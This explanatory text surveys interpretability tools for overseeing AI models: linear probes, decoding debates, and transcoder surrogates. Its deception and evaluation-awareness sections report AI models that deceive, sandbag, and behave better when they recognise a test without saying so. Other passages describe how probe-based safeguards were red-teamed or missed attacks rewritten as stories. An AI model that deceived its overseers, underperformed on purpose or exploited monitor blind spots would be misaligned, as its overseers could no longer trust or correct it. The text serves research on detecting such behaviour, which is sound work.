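Bengio and colleagues address two other objections. A system that predicts an election may influence it, and could in principle learn to make its own predictions come true. They propose asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect. This suits a guardrail, which has to estimate what an action would do if nobody stopped it, but it suits public forecasts less well because their readers live in the world where the forecast exists.

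The other objection is that a powerful predictor might contain a hidden agent. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Scientist AI's training objective would not depend on its interactions with the world and would have a single best solution, which the system would get closer to with more computing power. But the same best probabilities could be computed in more than one way. Huang and colleagues drastically changed a vision network's representations with little loss of accuracy, so accurate probabilities would not by themselves rule out an unwanted mechanism inside the Scientist AI.

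An overseer could also ask the system to justify each step of its explanation, as scientists do when they review each other's work. This would expose contradictions and unsupported steps. But the same system would produce both the explanation and the justifications, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the explanation describes the agent correctly. To test the explanation, the overseer would have to intervene on the agent and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation implies.

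## What does a probe on a model's activations show?

A behaviour forecaster can't distinguish two target models that give the same answers for different reasons, because it uses only their answers. The models' activations may still differ, so overseers read those too. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, which uses an activation to estimate the probability that some property is present, for example that the user wants help with a cyberattack.

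The linear mappings in the brain studies went from a network's activation to a brain response. A probe uses the same kind of weighted sum, but it goes from internal activity to a property that people have named:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives about 0.88. Training a probe takes five steps:

1. Choose a property and collect examples with and without it, such as requests for cyberattacks and ordinary coding questions.
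2. Label each example 1 or 0.
3. Run the target model on each example and save its activations at a chosen layer. The model computes one activation for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the probe also needs a rule for combining them, such as averaging.
4. Adjust the weights w and the constant b to minimise the cross-entropy loss. The target model's own weights stay fixed.
5. Test the probe on kinds of case that were absent from its training.

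How much one can conclude from a probe depends on the examples used to test it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give the example of a classifier that learns to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog. It would succeed using activity from almost any part of the visual system, even the retina, because any two different images produce different patterns there. Only a test with photographs of other cats and dogs could show that a region distinguishes cats from dogs.

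### Thresholds and false alarms

An overseer also has to choose a threshold, the probability above which the system acts. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that score above the threshold, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that don't. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives.

Harmful requests are rare, so most of a probe's flags can be false alarms even when its false-positive rate is low. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A high AUROC doesn't rule this out, because AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

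One way to choose a threshold is to put a price on each kind of error. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, does this for an imaginary customer-service system, assuming that a miss costs $50 and a false alarm costs $0.42. If r is the share of cases that are bad, then

expected cost per case = 50 × r × (false-negative rate) + 0.42 × (1 − r) × (false-positive rate)

If 2% of cases are bad, as Munigety assumes, a given rise in the false-negative rate matters about 2.4 times as much as the same rise in the false-positive rate. If only 1 case in 10,000 is bad, the false-positive rate matters 84 times as much as the false-negative rate. For similar reasons, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) gave false positives on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks when they set thresholds for Google's probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

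### Present, used, or represented as such?

If a probe for harmful requests passes its tests, one could draw three conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that the activations contain information about harm. The second is that the model uses this information, for instance to decide whether to refuse. The third is that the model represents harm itself, rather than something that usually accompanies it.

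A network with two hidden units shows the difference between containing information and using it. Let x be 1 if a request is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Both units copy x, but only one of them feeds the output:

a₁ = x and a₂ = x

output = 1 × a₁ + 0 × a₂

The network refuses when its output is 1. A probe on a₂ with the score 10a₂ − 5 gives a probability above 0.99 for every harmful request and below 0.01 for every harmless one. A probe on a₁ does exactly as well. Setting a₂ to 0 on every input doesn't change the network's output, so it still refuses every harmful request, but setting a₁ to 0 makes it comply with all of them. More data on the probes' accuracy would not have revealed this difference, because the two units have the same value on every input.

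The probe's weights don't reveal it either. A probe trained on both units with the usual penalty on large weights gives them equal weight. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a more extreme case from brain recordings. One site carries a signal plus noise, and a second site carries only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so a good classifier gives the second site a large negative weight even though it contains no information about the stimulus.

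Removing a unit can also mislead. Suppose the output is the larger of a₁ and a₂. The network uses both, but setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other still has the same value. Only removing both would show that the network needs the information.

Munigety found a similar pattern in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Munigety identified fifteen internal features that responded selectively to particular names. Removing one weakened the model's preference for the matching name, but with all fifteen removed the model still got 98% of the sentences right. The features accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so the remainder could have carried the same information.

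The claim that a model represents harm as such raises a different problem. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) sets out four criteria that neuroscientists use for claims about representation. Activity is sensitive to a property if it changes when the property does. It is specific to the property if it still changes with it when researchers hold a related property fixed. It is invariant to another feature if changing only that feature does not affect it. It is functional if it causes a behavioural response. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) uses the same four terms and notes that researchers have studied all four criteria in a brain area that responds to faces.

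An accurate probe establishes sensitivity. It can't establish specificity if all the harmful requests in the data share another feature that the harmless ones lack, such as the word "bomb". Functionality depends on whether the model uses what the probe detects, and the two-unit network shows that a probe can't establish this.

Philosophers disagree about what else representation requires. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding's criteria require a language model to use the information for its task, and also include a condition about misrepresentation, since errors in a representation should explain failures. The paper itself leaves that condition out. That condition would help an overseer ask whether a model complied with a dangerous request because it misjudged the request or despite judging it correctly.

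### Reading a stimulus from brain activity

Neuroscientists had already argued over this inference. They call what a probe does "decoding", as when a classifier predicts from a brain scan what a person is looking at. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) coin the term "decoder's dictum" for the principle that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence about what the activity represents. They argue that the dictum is false.

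There is a reasonable case for using a linear classifier to find out what the brain represents. If a pattern of activity represents something for the brain's own use, some later part of the brain must be able to read it. In a common simple model, a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear classifier does. So if the classifier can extract the information, a neuron that receives the same activity could too. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that researchers sometimes call such information "explicit". Researchers tend to distrust more powerful, nonlinear classifiers because these can extract information that the brain may be unable to use.

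Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any combination of signals that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. For example, classifiers can decode the angle of a striped pattern from scans of V1. But V1 neurons that respond most to the same angle sit in columns too fine for the scanner to resolve, so the classifier must be using something else, possibly a large-scale bias in how V1 maps the visual field. In another study, the direction of motion was easier to decode from V1 (86% accuracy) than from an area that specialises in motion (65%).

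Failures to decode are also hard to interpret. Recordings from single neurons in a face-processing part of the macaque brain show a strong representation of whose face the animal is seeing, but classifiers couldn't decode the face's identity from brain scans.

Some of these examples depend on brain scans being blurry, which isn't a problem for overseers with full access to a model. But a classifier's tendency to use any pattern that helps it predict is a bigger problem for them, because each activation gives it thousands of numbers to combine. Testing on held-out data catches overfitting, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the information the classifier found.

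One reply to Ritchie and colleagues is that decoding becomes good evidence when it also predicts behaviour. In one experiment, people judged shapes while in a scanner. Researchers could decode the shape category from both early visual areas and a later area, the lateral occipital cortex, but from the later area only when the person answered correctly. This suggests that people's answers depended on the later area.

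Ritchie and colleagues accept this as better but insufficient evidence. A brain area may contain information that correlates with behaviour even though the brain uses a transformed version of that information elsewhere. They would be more convinced if a psychological theory, applied to the decoded activity, predicted behaviour in detail. For example, a standard theory of decisions predicts that people respond faster when the evidence is further from the boundary between two answers, and experiments have found this relation when distance is measured from a classifier's boundary. This test is demanding, but it still tests only prediction, because nobody has changed the activity to see whether the response time changes.

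Gessell, Geib and De Brigard raise a different objection in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*. They imagine a neuroscientist who trains a classifier to distinguish brain activity for pictures of living and non-living things. A colleague later finds her data without the labels. All the living things happen to be small and all the non-living things large, so a classifier the colleague trains for size works just as well on the same patterns. The data don't determine whether the activity represents life or size.

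Gessell and colleagues agree that running another experiment with large animals and small objects is the right response, but they say that some further category will always fit the new data too. A simulation in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* shows that even the inferred format can be wrong. The researchers decoded binary representations of numbers from the numbers' decimal features, because a systematic mapping connects the two systems.

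Overseers are better placed than neuroscientists here because they can easily generate thousands of new test cases. They can't rule out every rival property, but they can rule out those that wouldn't always occur together with the property of interest when people use the model.

### Control tasks and removal experiments

Language researchers faced a similar problem when they used probes to look for grammar. If a probe can label words as nouns or verbs, the model may represent the grammar of the sentence, or the probe may have learned from its own training examples which words are nouns.

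In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. They gave each word a random label, kept the label the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. A language model has no reason to represent random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

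selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe gets 97% of the real labels right and 92% of the random ones. Its selectivity is only 5 percentage points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents grammar. A simpler probe that gets 95% of the real labels and 70% of the random ones right would be better evidence, despite its lower accuracy, because its selectivity is 25 points.

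Control tasks don't test whether the model uses the information. Yanai Elazar and colleagues addressed that in 2021 with what they called amnesic probing, in which researchers delete the information a probe has found and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. The basic operation removes one direction from an activation a:

new activation = a − (a · u)u

Here u is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and a · u measures how far the activation extends in that direction. After the removal, the probe gives every input the same score. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so researchers may have to repeat the removal many times.

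According to Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) in *Decodability is Not Causality*, the main result of this work is that how well one can probe for a property need not correlate with how much it matters for the model's task. They add that later researchers require the removal in such experiments to be complete, since the model may otherwise use what is left, and selective, since the behaviour may otherwise change because of damage to something else.

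### Probes in use at Google and Anthropic

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect when users ask Gemini, the company's language model, for help with cyberattacks. Their work helped the company decide which probes to deploy in public versions of Gemini. Probes are attractive because they use activations the model has already computed. Having another language model read every request instead might double the cost of running the system.

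Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short inputs, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on attacks hidden in very large amounts of code. The simplest probe, which averages its scores over all tokens, missed 13.69% of attacks in short inputs and 99.13% of those in long ones.

Averaging explains much of this. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and every harmless token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The activations of the harmful tokens still contain the information, but averaging dilutes it.

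The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, after some additional processing. It missed 8.58% of short attacks and 3.03% of long ones, and wrongly flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts. When another model had rewritten the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42.46% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the requests as text, missed 20.65% of these rewritten attacks, at more than 10,000 times the cost. Kramár and colleagues found it best to use a probe for most requests and pass the uncertain ones to a language model.

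Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe reads the model's activations as it writes, and a separate classifier examines any exchange that scores above a threshold. The final score for those exchanges combines both:

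final score = 0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (classifier's score)

The researchers ran this system in the background on real traffic for a month. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the next stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. People the company recruited to attack the system spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, but no method that worked on all eight target questions.

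These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the probe contributed. Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence from an earlier test, in which adding a probe to a classifier stopped more attacks than adding a second classifier did. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. The probe therefore seems to detect something useful that the classifiers miss, though these results could occur even if Claude doesn't use that information itself.

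### Deception is harder to define

An overseer would also like to know when a model is lying. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using role-playing scenarios in which the model responded either honestly or deceptively. They tested the probe on three other kinds of deception without further training. The probe reached AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests involving insider trading, but only 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

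The activations contained information about deception in all three tests. Yoo and Skapars trained new probes on each kind of deception, using only the 100 directions in which activations varied most in the role-playing data, and these probes scored from 0.869 to 0.950. The original probe had learned a direction that distinguished honest from deceptive role-playing but often failed elsewhere.

Yoo and Skapars made some progress on this by having a language model describe each of the 100 directions and judge how likely it was to apply beyond role-playing. A probe restricted to the 19 best candidates scored 0.881 on one of the insider-trading tests, up from 0.706. On sandbagging, its score rose only from 0.606 to 0.662. They didn't remove any of these directions from the model, so the improvement isn't evidence that Llama uses them to deceive.

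There may not be a single property for a deception probe to find. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the best universal probe raised AUROC by only 0.032 over an earlier probe, while choosing a probe to suit each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger figure comes from choosing probes after seeing the results, so it is an upper limit on what an overseer could expect. They also report that existing probes flag some honest responses and rely on spurious correlations. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and train a probe for each.

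### Does the model think it is being tested?

Researchers also probe for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and may not mention the test in its written reasoning. A probe could be valuable here, but researchers can check whether it works only if they know which prompts the model recognised as tests.

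*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built so that probe results can be checked against a known answer. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They applied ten probes to the activations from before the symbol appeared. The probes came from the original model, so none was trained to detect the symbol.

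The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. It scored 0.794 on ordinary user conversations but close to chance on two of the other sets. Another probe, which compares the model's average activations on prompts that describe a test with those on prompts that describe real use, had a median of 0.485. It scored 0.931 on one set, but every prompt in that set began with "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

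Yet the probe with a median of 0.485 found a direction that strongly influenced the model. Donnelly and colleagues added this direction to the model's activations at six layers. On a benchmark where the probe did no better than chance (AUROC 0.494), pushing the activations towards "evaluation" raised the share of answers with the symbol from 11.7% to 56.4%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 0.2%.

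So a direction can control behaviour and still be useless for predicting it. This may be because the researchers read activations at one layer but changed them at six, or because a strong artificial change produces the symbol through a process the model doesn't normally use. The symbol is also an imperfect label, since it followed signs of a test question much more closely than signs that someone was checking the model's intentions. These results come from one specially trained model.

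### What an intervention adds

Tiwari and colleagues tested how much a model uses the information that a truth probe detects. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give false "True" or "False" answers to factual questions. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned collection. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

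They then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The features that ranked high only for the probe had the largest effect on the probe's score, so the probe relied heavily on information that had little effect on the answer.

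The contrast was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the data and removed them on the other half. Removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing those that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%. Part of the contrast may also come from how they ranked the features, because a feature can align closely with a probe but rarely be active. When they also accounted for how active the features were, removing the top 16 changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 that aligned most closely with the probe. Probe weights are therefore a poor guide to what a model uses, but combining a probe with data on how active the features are gives a better one.

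Removing the shared features made the model answer "False" more often but didn't make it honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. An overseer who had called these "honesty features" because a truth probe relied on them would have been wrong about what they do.

Other experiments show that the places where a probe can read information can differ from the places where changing the activations affects the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations that correspond to the objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from these activations, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only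 Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the full activation of the model Chameleon-7B performed at its maximum in every layer, while the effect of intervening peaked in layer 5.

On its own, a probe best supports the claim that information is present in the activations, provided it beats a suitable control baseline on held-out cases. Showing that the information is about the property the probe is named for requires tests that separate that property from features that usually occur with it, and the role-playing deception probe did poorly on two of its three tests of this kind. Probe accuracy also doesn't establish that the model uses the information. An intervention can, by showing that the model's behaviour depends on it. However, if removing the information has no effect, the model may only have a backup, and a strong push on the activations may create an effect that is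 absent from normal processing. Someone who plans to make a model honest by deleting the direction that a deception probe found needs to know whether the model uses the information, but someone who only wants an alarm for cyberattack requests doesn't.

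## When a simpler network stands in for the original, whose mechanism is explained?

Researchers who want to know the steps a target model takes from a request to an answer, which a probe doesn't show, often train a more readable surrogate to imitate the model and study that instead. Their findings explain the surrogate, and they also explain the target only if the two work in the same way.

### Copying a model's answers

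The simplest approach is distillation. Researchers collect the target's outputs f(x) for many inputs and train a simple model g, such as a short list of rules or a linear formula, to reproduce them:

loss = average of [f(x) − g(x)]² + λ × (complexity of g)

The first term rewards imitation and the second penalises complexity, measured for instance by the number of rules. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the researchers will give up for a simpler surrogate. With LIME, a popular method, they fit a surrogate for one case at a time by altering a single input many times and fitting a linear formula to the target's answers.

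This loss doesn't include the target's intermediate steps. Suppose the target takes a number x, adds 1, squares the result and subtracts 1, while the surrogate multiplies x by x + 2. They agree on every input because (x + 1)² − 1 = x(x + 2). But when x is 3, the target computes 4 and then 16 before reaching 15, while the surrogate computes only 5 before reaching 15.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin describes COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS. The linear model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of doing the same.

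Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. For example, if scores fall steeply with age only among the young, a straight line can't fit the curve. If one racial group is younger on average, a term for race will partly correct the line's errors. The surrogate would then predict the scores fairly well while wrongly attributing part of them to race.

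### Simplified models that match until the data change

Researchers can also simplify some of a network's internal parts and keep the rest. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such simplified models still behave like the original on new kinds of data. They trained small language models on sequences of brackets, such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The models had to predict the next closing bracket, which required finding the most recent bracket that was still open.

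The models did this with attention, which compares lists of numbers to select which earlier positions to use. Friedman and colleagues reduced these lists to the few dimensions that varied most across 1,000 training sequences. With only four dimensions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the simplified model would have underestimated the original.

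Another simplification had the opposite problem and would have led people to overestimate the original model. Friedman and colleagues made the model attend to a single bracket instead of spreading its attention. On sequences nested more deeply than those in training, the original was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified version did slightly better. The researchers found similar gaps between original and simplified versions of larger models that had to complete code in programming languages they hadn't seen.

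### Replacing layers with readable features

More recent surrogates imitate a language model's internal steps as well as its answers. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. A transcoder is a network that predicts an MLP's output from its input, using many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders for language models with up to 1.4 billion weights and used them to study how GPT-2 computes whether one number is greater than another.

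Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a version at Anthropic called the cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If xℓ is the information that layer ℓ reads, the features' activity at that layer is

aℓ = JumpReLU(Wℓxℓ)

JumpReLU keeps any value above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The predicted MLP output adds up contributions from features at this layer and all earlier ones:

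ŷℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ aℓ

W and D are tables of weights. Training adjusts them to minimise

loss = Σ ‖ŷℓ − yℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × dᵢ × aᵢ)

The first sum runs over layers and compares each prediction with the MLP's real output, yℓ. The second runs over features, where aᵢ is a feature's activity, dᵢ is the overall size of its output weights, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, this term roughly counts the active features, so it favours descriptions that use few.

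The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model, had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for a 10-million-feature transcoder for a small 18-layer research model.

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model that can run on its own, but errors in one layer then feed into the next. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

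Other researchers report much closer matches. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion weights matched the original on 98.7% of tokens. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes transcoders that replace all 32 MLPs in an image generator and produce pictures that are qualitatively the same but not identical. These results aren't comparable with the 50%, because they come from different models and tasks. The 98.7% was measured on prompts from a study of agents' memory, whereas Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and left out the easy tokens. A match rate is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it covers.

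### From Dallas to Austin

A replacement that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model. They copy the original's attention patterns and normalisation factors for that prompt, hold them fixed, and add the transcoder's error back at every layer:

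corrected output = ŷℓ + (yℓ − ŷℓ) = yℓ

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this model can match the original's activations exactly on that prompt. But the formula guarantees the match. Even a transcoder that always predicted zero would match just as well, because the error terms would supply everything.

The share of the computation that passes through readable features is a more informative measure. For one prompt, 61% of the influence on the output ran from the words of the prompt through features, and the rest involved error terms. With separate transcoders for each layer, this share was 37%.

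The features and their connections form an attribution graph. The strength of a connection is the source feature's activity multiplied by the weight between the two features:

contribution = activity of source × weight from source to target

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a feature that promotes the word "Austin", and a "capital" feature has an activity of 3 and a weight of 1. They contribute 2 and 3, so the "Austin" feature receives 5. Real graphs can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and accounts for about 20% less of the behaviour.

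*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Claude might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin", and there was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

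Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing activations in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and made Claude name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made Claude give answers that weren't capitals. They then found "California" features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

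This result is strong evidence that a signal about the state affects Claude's answer and that Claude combines it with the request for a capital. If Claude had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state inside the network should not have produced California's capital while the prompt still said Dallas. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the check is partly independent of the surrogate because Claude produces the answer. A surrogate that misrepresented Claude would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

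Šekrst and Geld add that the features still belong to the transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues found the "Texas" features in the surrogate and grouped them by hand, although they did so before measuring the effects. The experiment shows that adding and removing certain patterns of activity has the predicted effect, but not that Claude has separate parts for Texas and California or that the transcoder divides the computation the way Claude does.

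Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in Claude's output, because some of the effects inside the network are weaker evidence. The method fixes the MLP outputs in the layers that the researchers change, so some direct effects of one feature on another have to agree with the graph. Setting a feature to zero often wasn't enough to change the output, so they had to push it to a negative multiple of its normal activity. They suspect this is because the features capture only part of the mechanism. The method also keeps Claude's attention patterns at their original values, so it doesn't show how Claude would respond if those patterns could change too.

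Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs for the 18-layer model more systematically. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. They also compared the effects of making the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The local replacement model therefore predicts short chains of cause and effect fairly well, but is much less reliable for long ones.

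Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Ameisen and colleagues describe some of the failures. In one, Claude was given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Claude answered "B" because of a feature active on the text after "(B)". It didn't show how Claude identified 1945 as the right answer, because that step depended on attention, which the graph takes as given.

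Claude refused another prompt, a request in scrambled spelling for malware that searches for passwords. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. A transcoder has trouble imitating the model on unusual prompts because they differ from the transcoder's training data. This is a serious weakness for oversight, since people trying to get past a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

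### Shortcuts that the original doesn't take

Friedman and colleagues showed that a surrogate can diverge from its target on new data. Researchers have since used small networks with known mechanisms to study why training produces unfaithful surrogates. They have also found that a surrogate can compute its outputs through different steps from the target's, even on inputs where the outputs match perfectly.

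In the informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares the problem to sorting a list, which different algorithms can do with the same result. If two sorting algorithms had to have the same contents in memory after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm. Transcoders have to match the target layer by layer, so one might hope this keeps them faithful too.

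Olah's example shows that a transcoder can match a network's outputs without using the same mechanism. The target network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, treating every number separately. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate it on random lists, and the transcoder learned the target's method. But when one list, [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …], made up about 5% of the training data, the transcoder also learned a feature that recognised that list and produced the whole answer at once, although the target had memorised nothing. The sparsity penalty caused this difference because it is lower for one active feature than for three.

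Such a feature could have the form

addition to the output = p × ReLU(p·x − 2)

Here p is the repeated list, p·x is the sum of the first three numbers of the input x, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. For the repeated list, the sum is 3, so the feature correctly adds 1 to each of the first three outputs. If the second number rises from 1 to 1.1, only the second output rises in the target, but this feature raises all three outputs in the surrogate.

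Olah therefore proposes comparing the two networks' Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Penalising differences between them removed the memorised feature from the toy model but left other features slightly distorted. Olah doubts that real transcoders should match the original network's Jacobian perfectly, because part of it may come from unrelated concepts that share the same neurons.

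Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps. The researchers behind *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* built a network by hand to answer a question about four inputs a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. It had to say whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer computes four intermediate values:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

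The second layer combines them:

output = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If both pairs differ, two of the intermediate values are 1 and the output is 1. Otherwise the output is 0. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no features in the second layer. Features in the first layer responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, as a lookup table would.

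Intervening on e shows the difference between the target and the surrogate. If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are both 1. Setting e to zero changes the target's output from 1 to 0. The surrogate computes its answer directly from the inputs, so the same change would leave its answer at 1.

This result is a problem for one definition of faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which means giving the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which means going through the same steps. They define the second as a close match between the activations the explanation implies at each layer and the model's real ones. By that definition, the lookup table is perfectly faithful on all 16 inputs because it has the right values at every layer, even though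 it is wrong about which values produce which. A better definition would also require the explanation to predict what happens when one of the values changes.

The researchers trace the problem to the sparsity penalty. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty, because the penalty depends on the combined length of the feature's output weights. If one feature writes to four layers with weights of length 1 each, the combined length is √4, or 2, whereas four separate features writing to one layer each would have a total length of 4. Training therefore favours a few early features that write to many layers.

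The researchers found signs of this in real language models. In GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder often used more than three times as many features in its first layer as in later ones, while a comparable set of single-layer transcoders used similar numbers throughout. The two types can also lead to different explanations of the same answer. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, has memorised a common software licence and completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The single-layer transcoders contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which helped to produce the word. Suppressing these features in Gemma changed "sell" to "selling", and the features had a similar effect in a licence the researchers made up. The researchers found no such features in the cross-layer transcoder, so it made the answer look like pure memorisation.

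Nobody knows Gemma's true mechanism, so the researchers accept that the cross-layer version might be right and the other might include structure that Gemma doesn't have. But the suppression experiment is evidence that the verb features, or something close to them, have a real effect in Gemma.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked which features of single-layer transcoders correspond to anything in the MLP they imitate. They searched 13 publicly available transcoders for features whose input and output weights both closely match those of a single neuron in the MLP. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, such features were a minority but accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activity.

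The features that matched neurons were also much more stable across training runs. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 94% of the 8,100 matching features (7,600) had a close counterpart in a transcoder from a second run, compared with about 9% of the other 24,000 or so. Both runs had the same target, so features that change between them are poor candidates for parts of its mechanism. The matching features also accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's.

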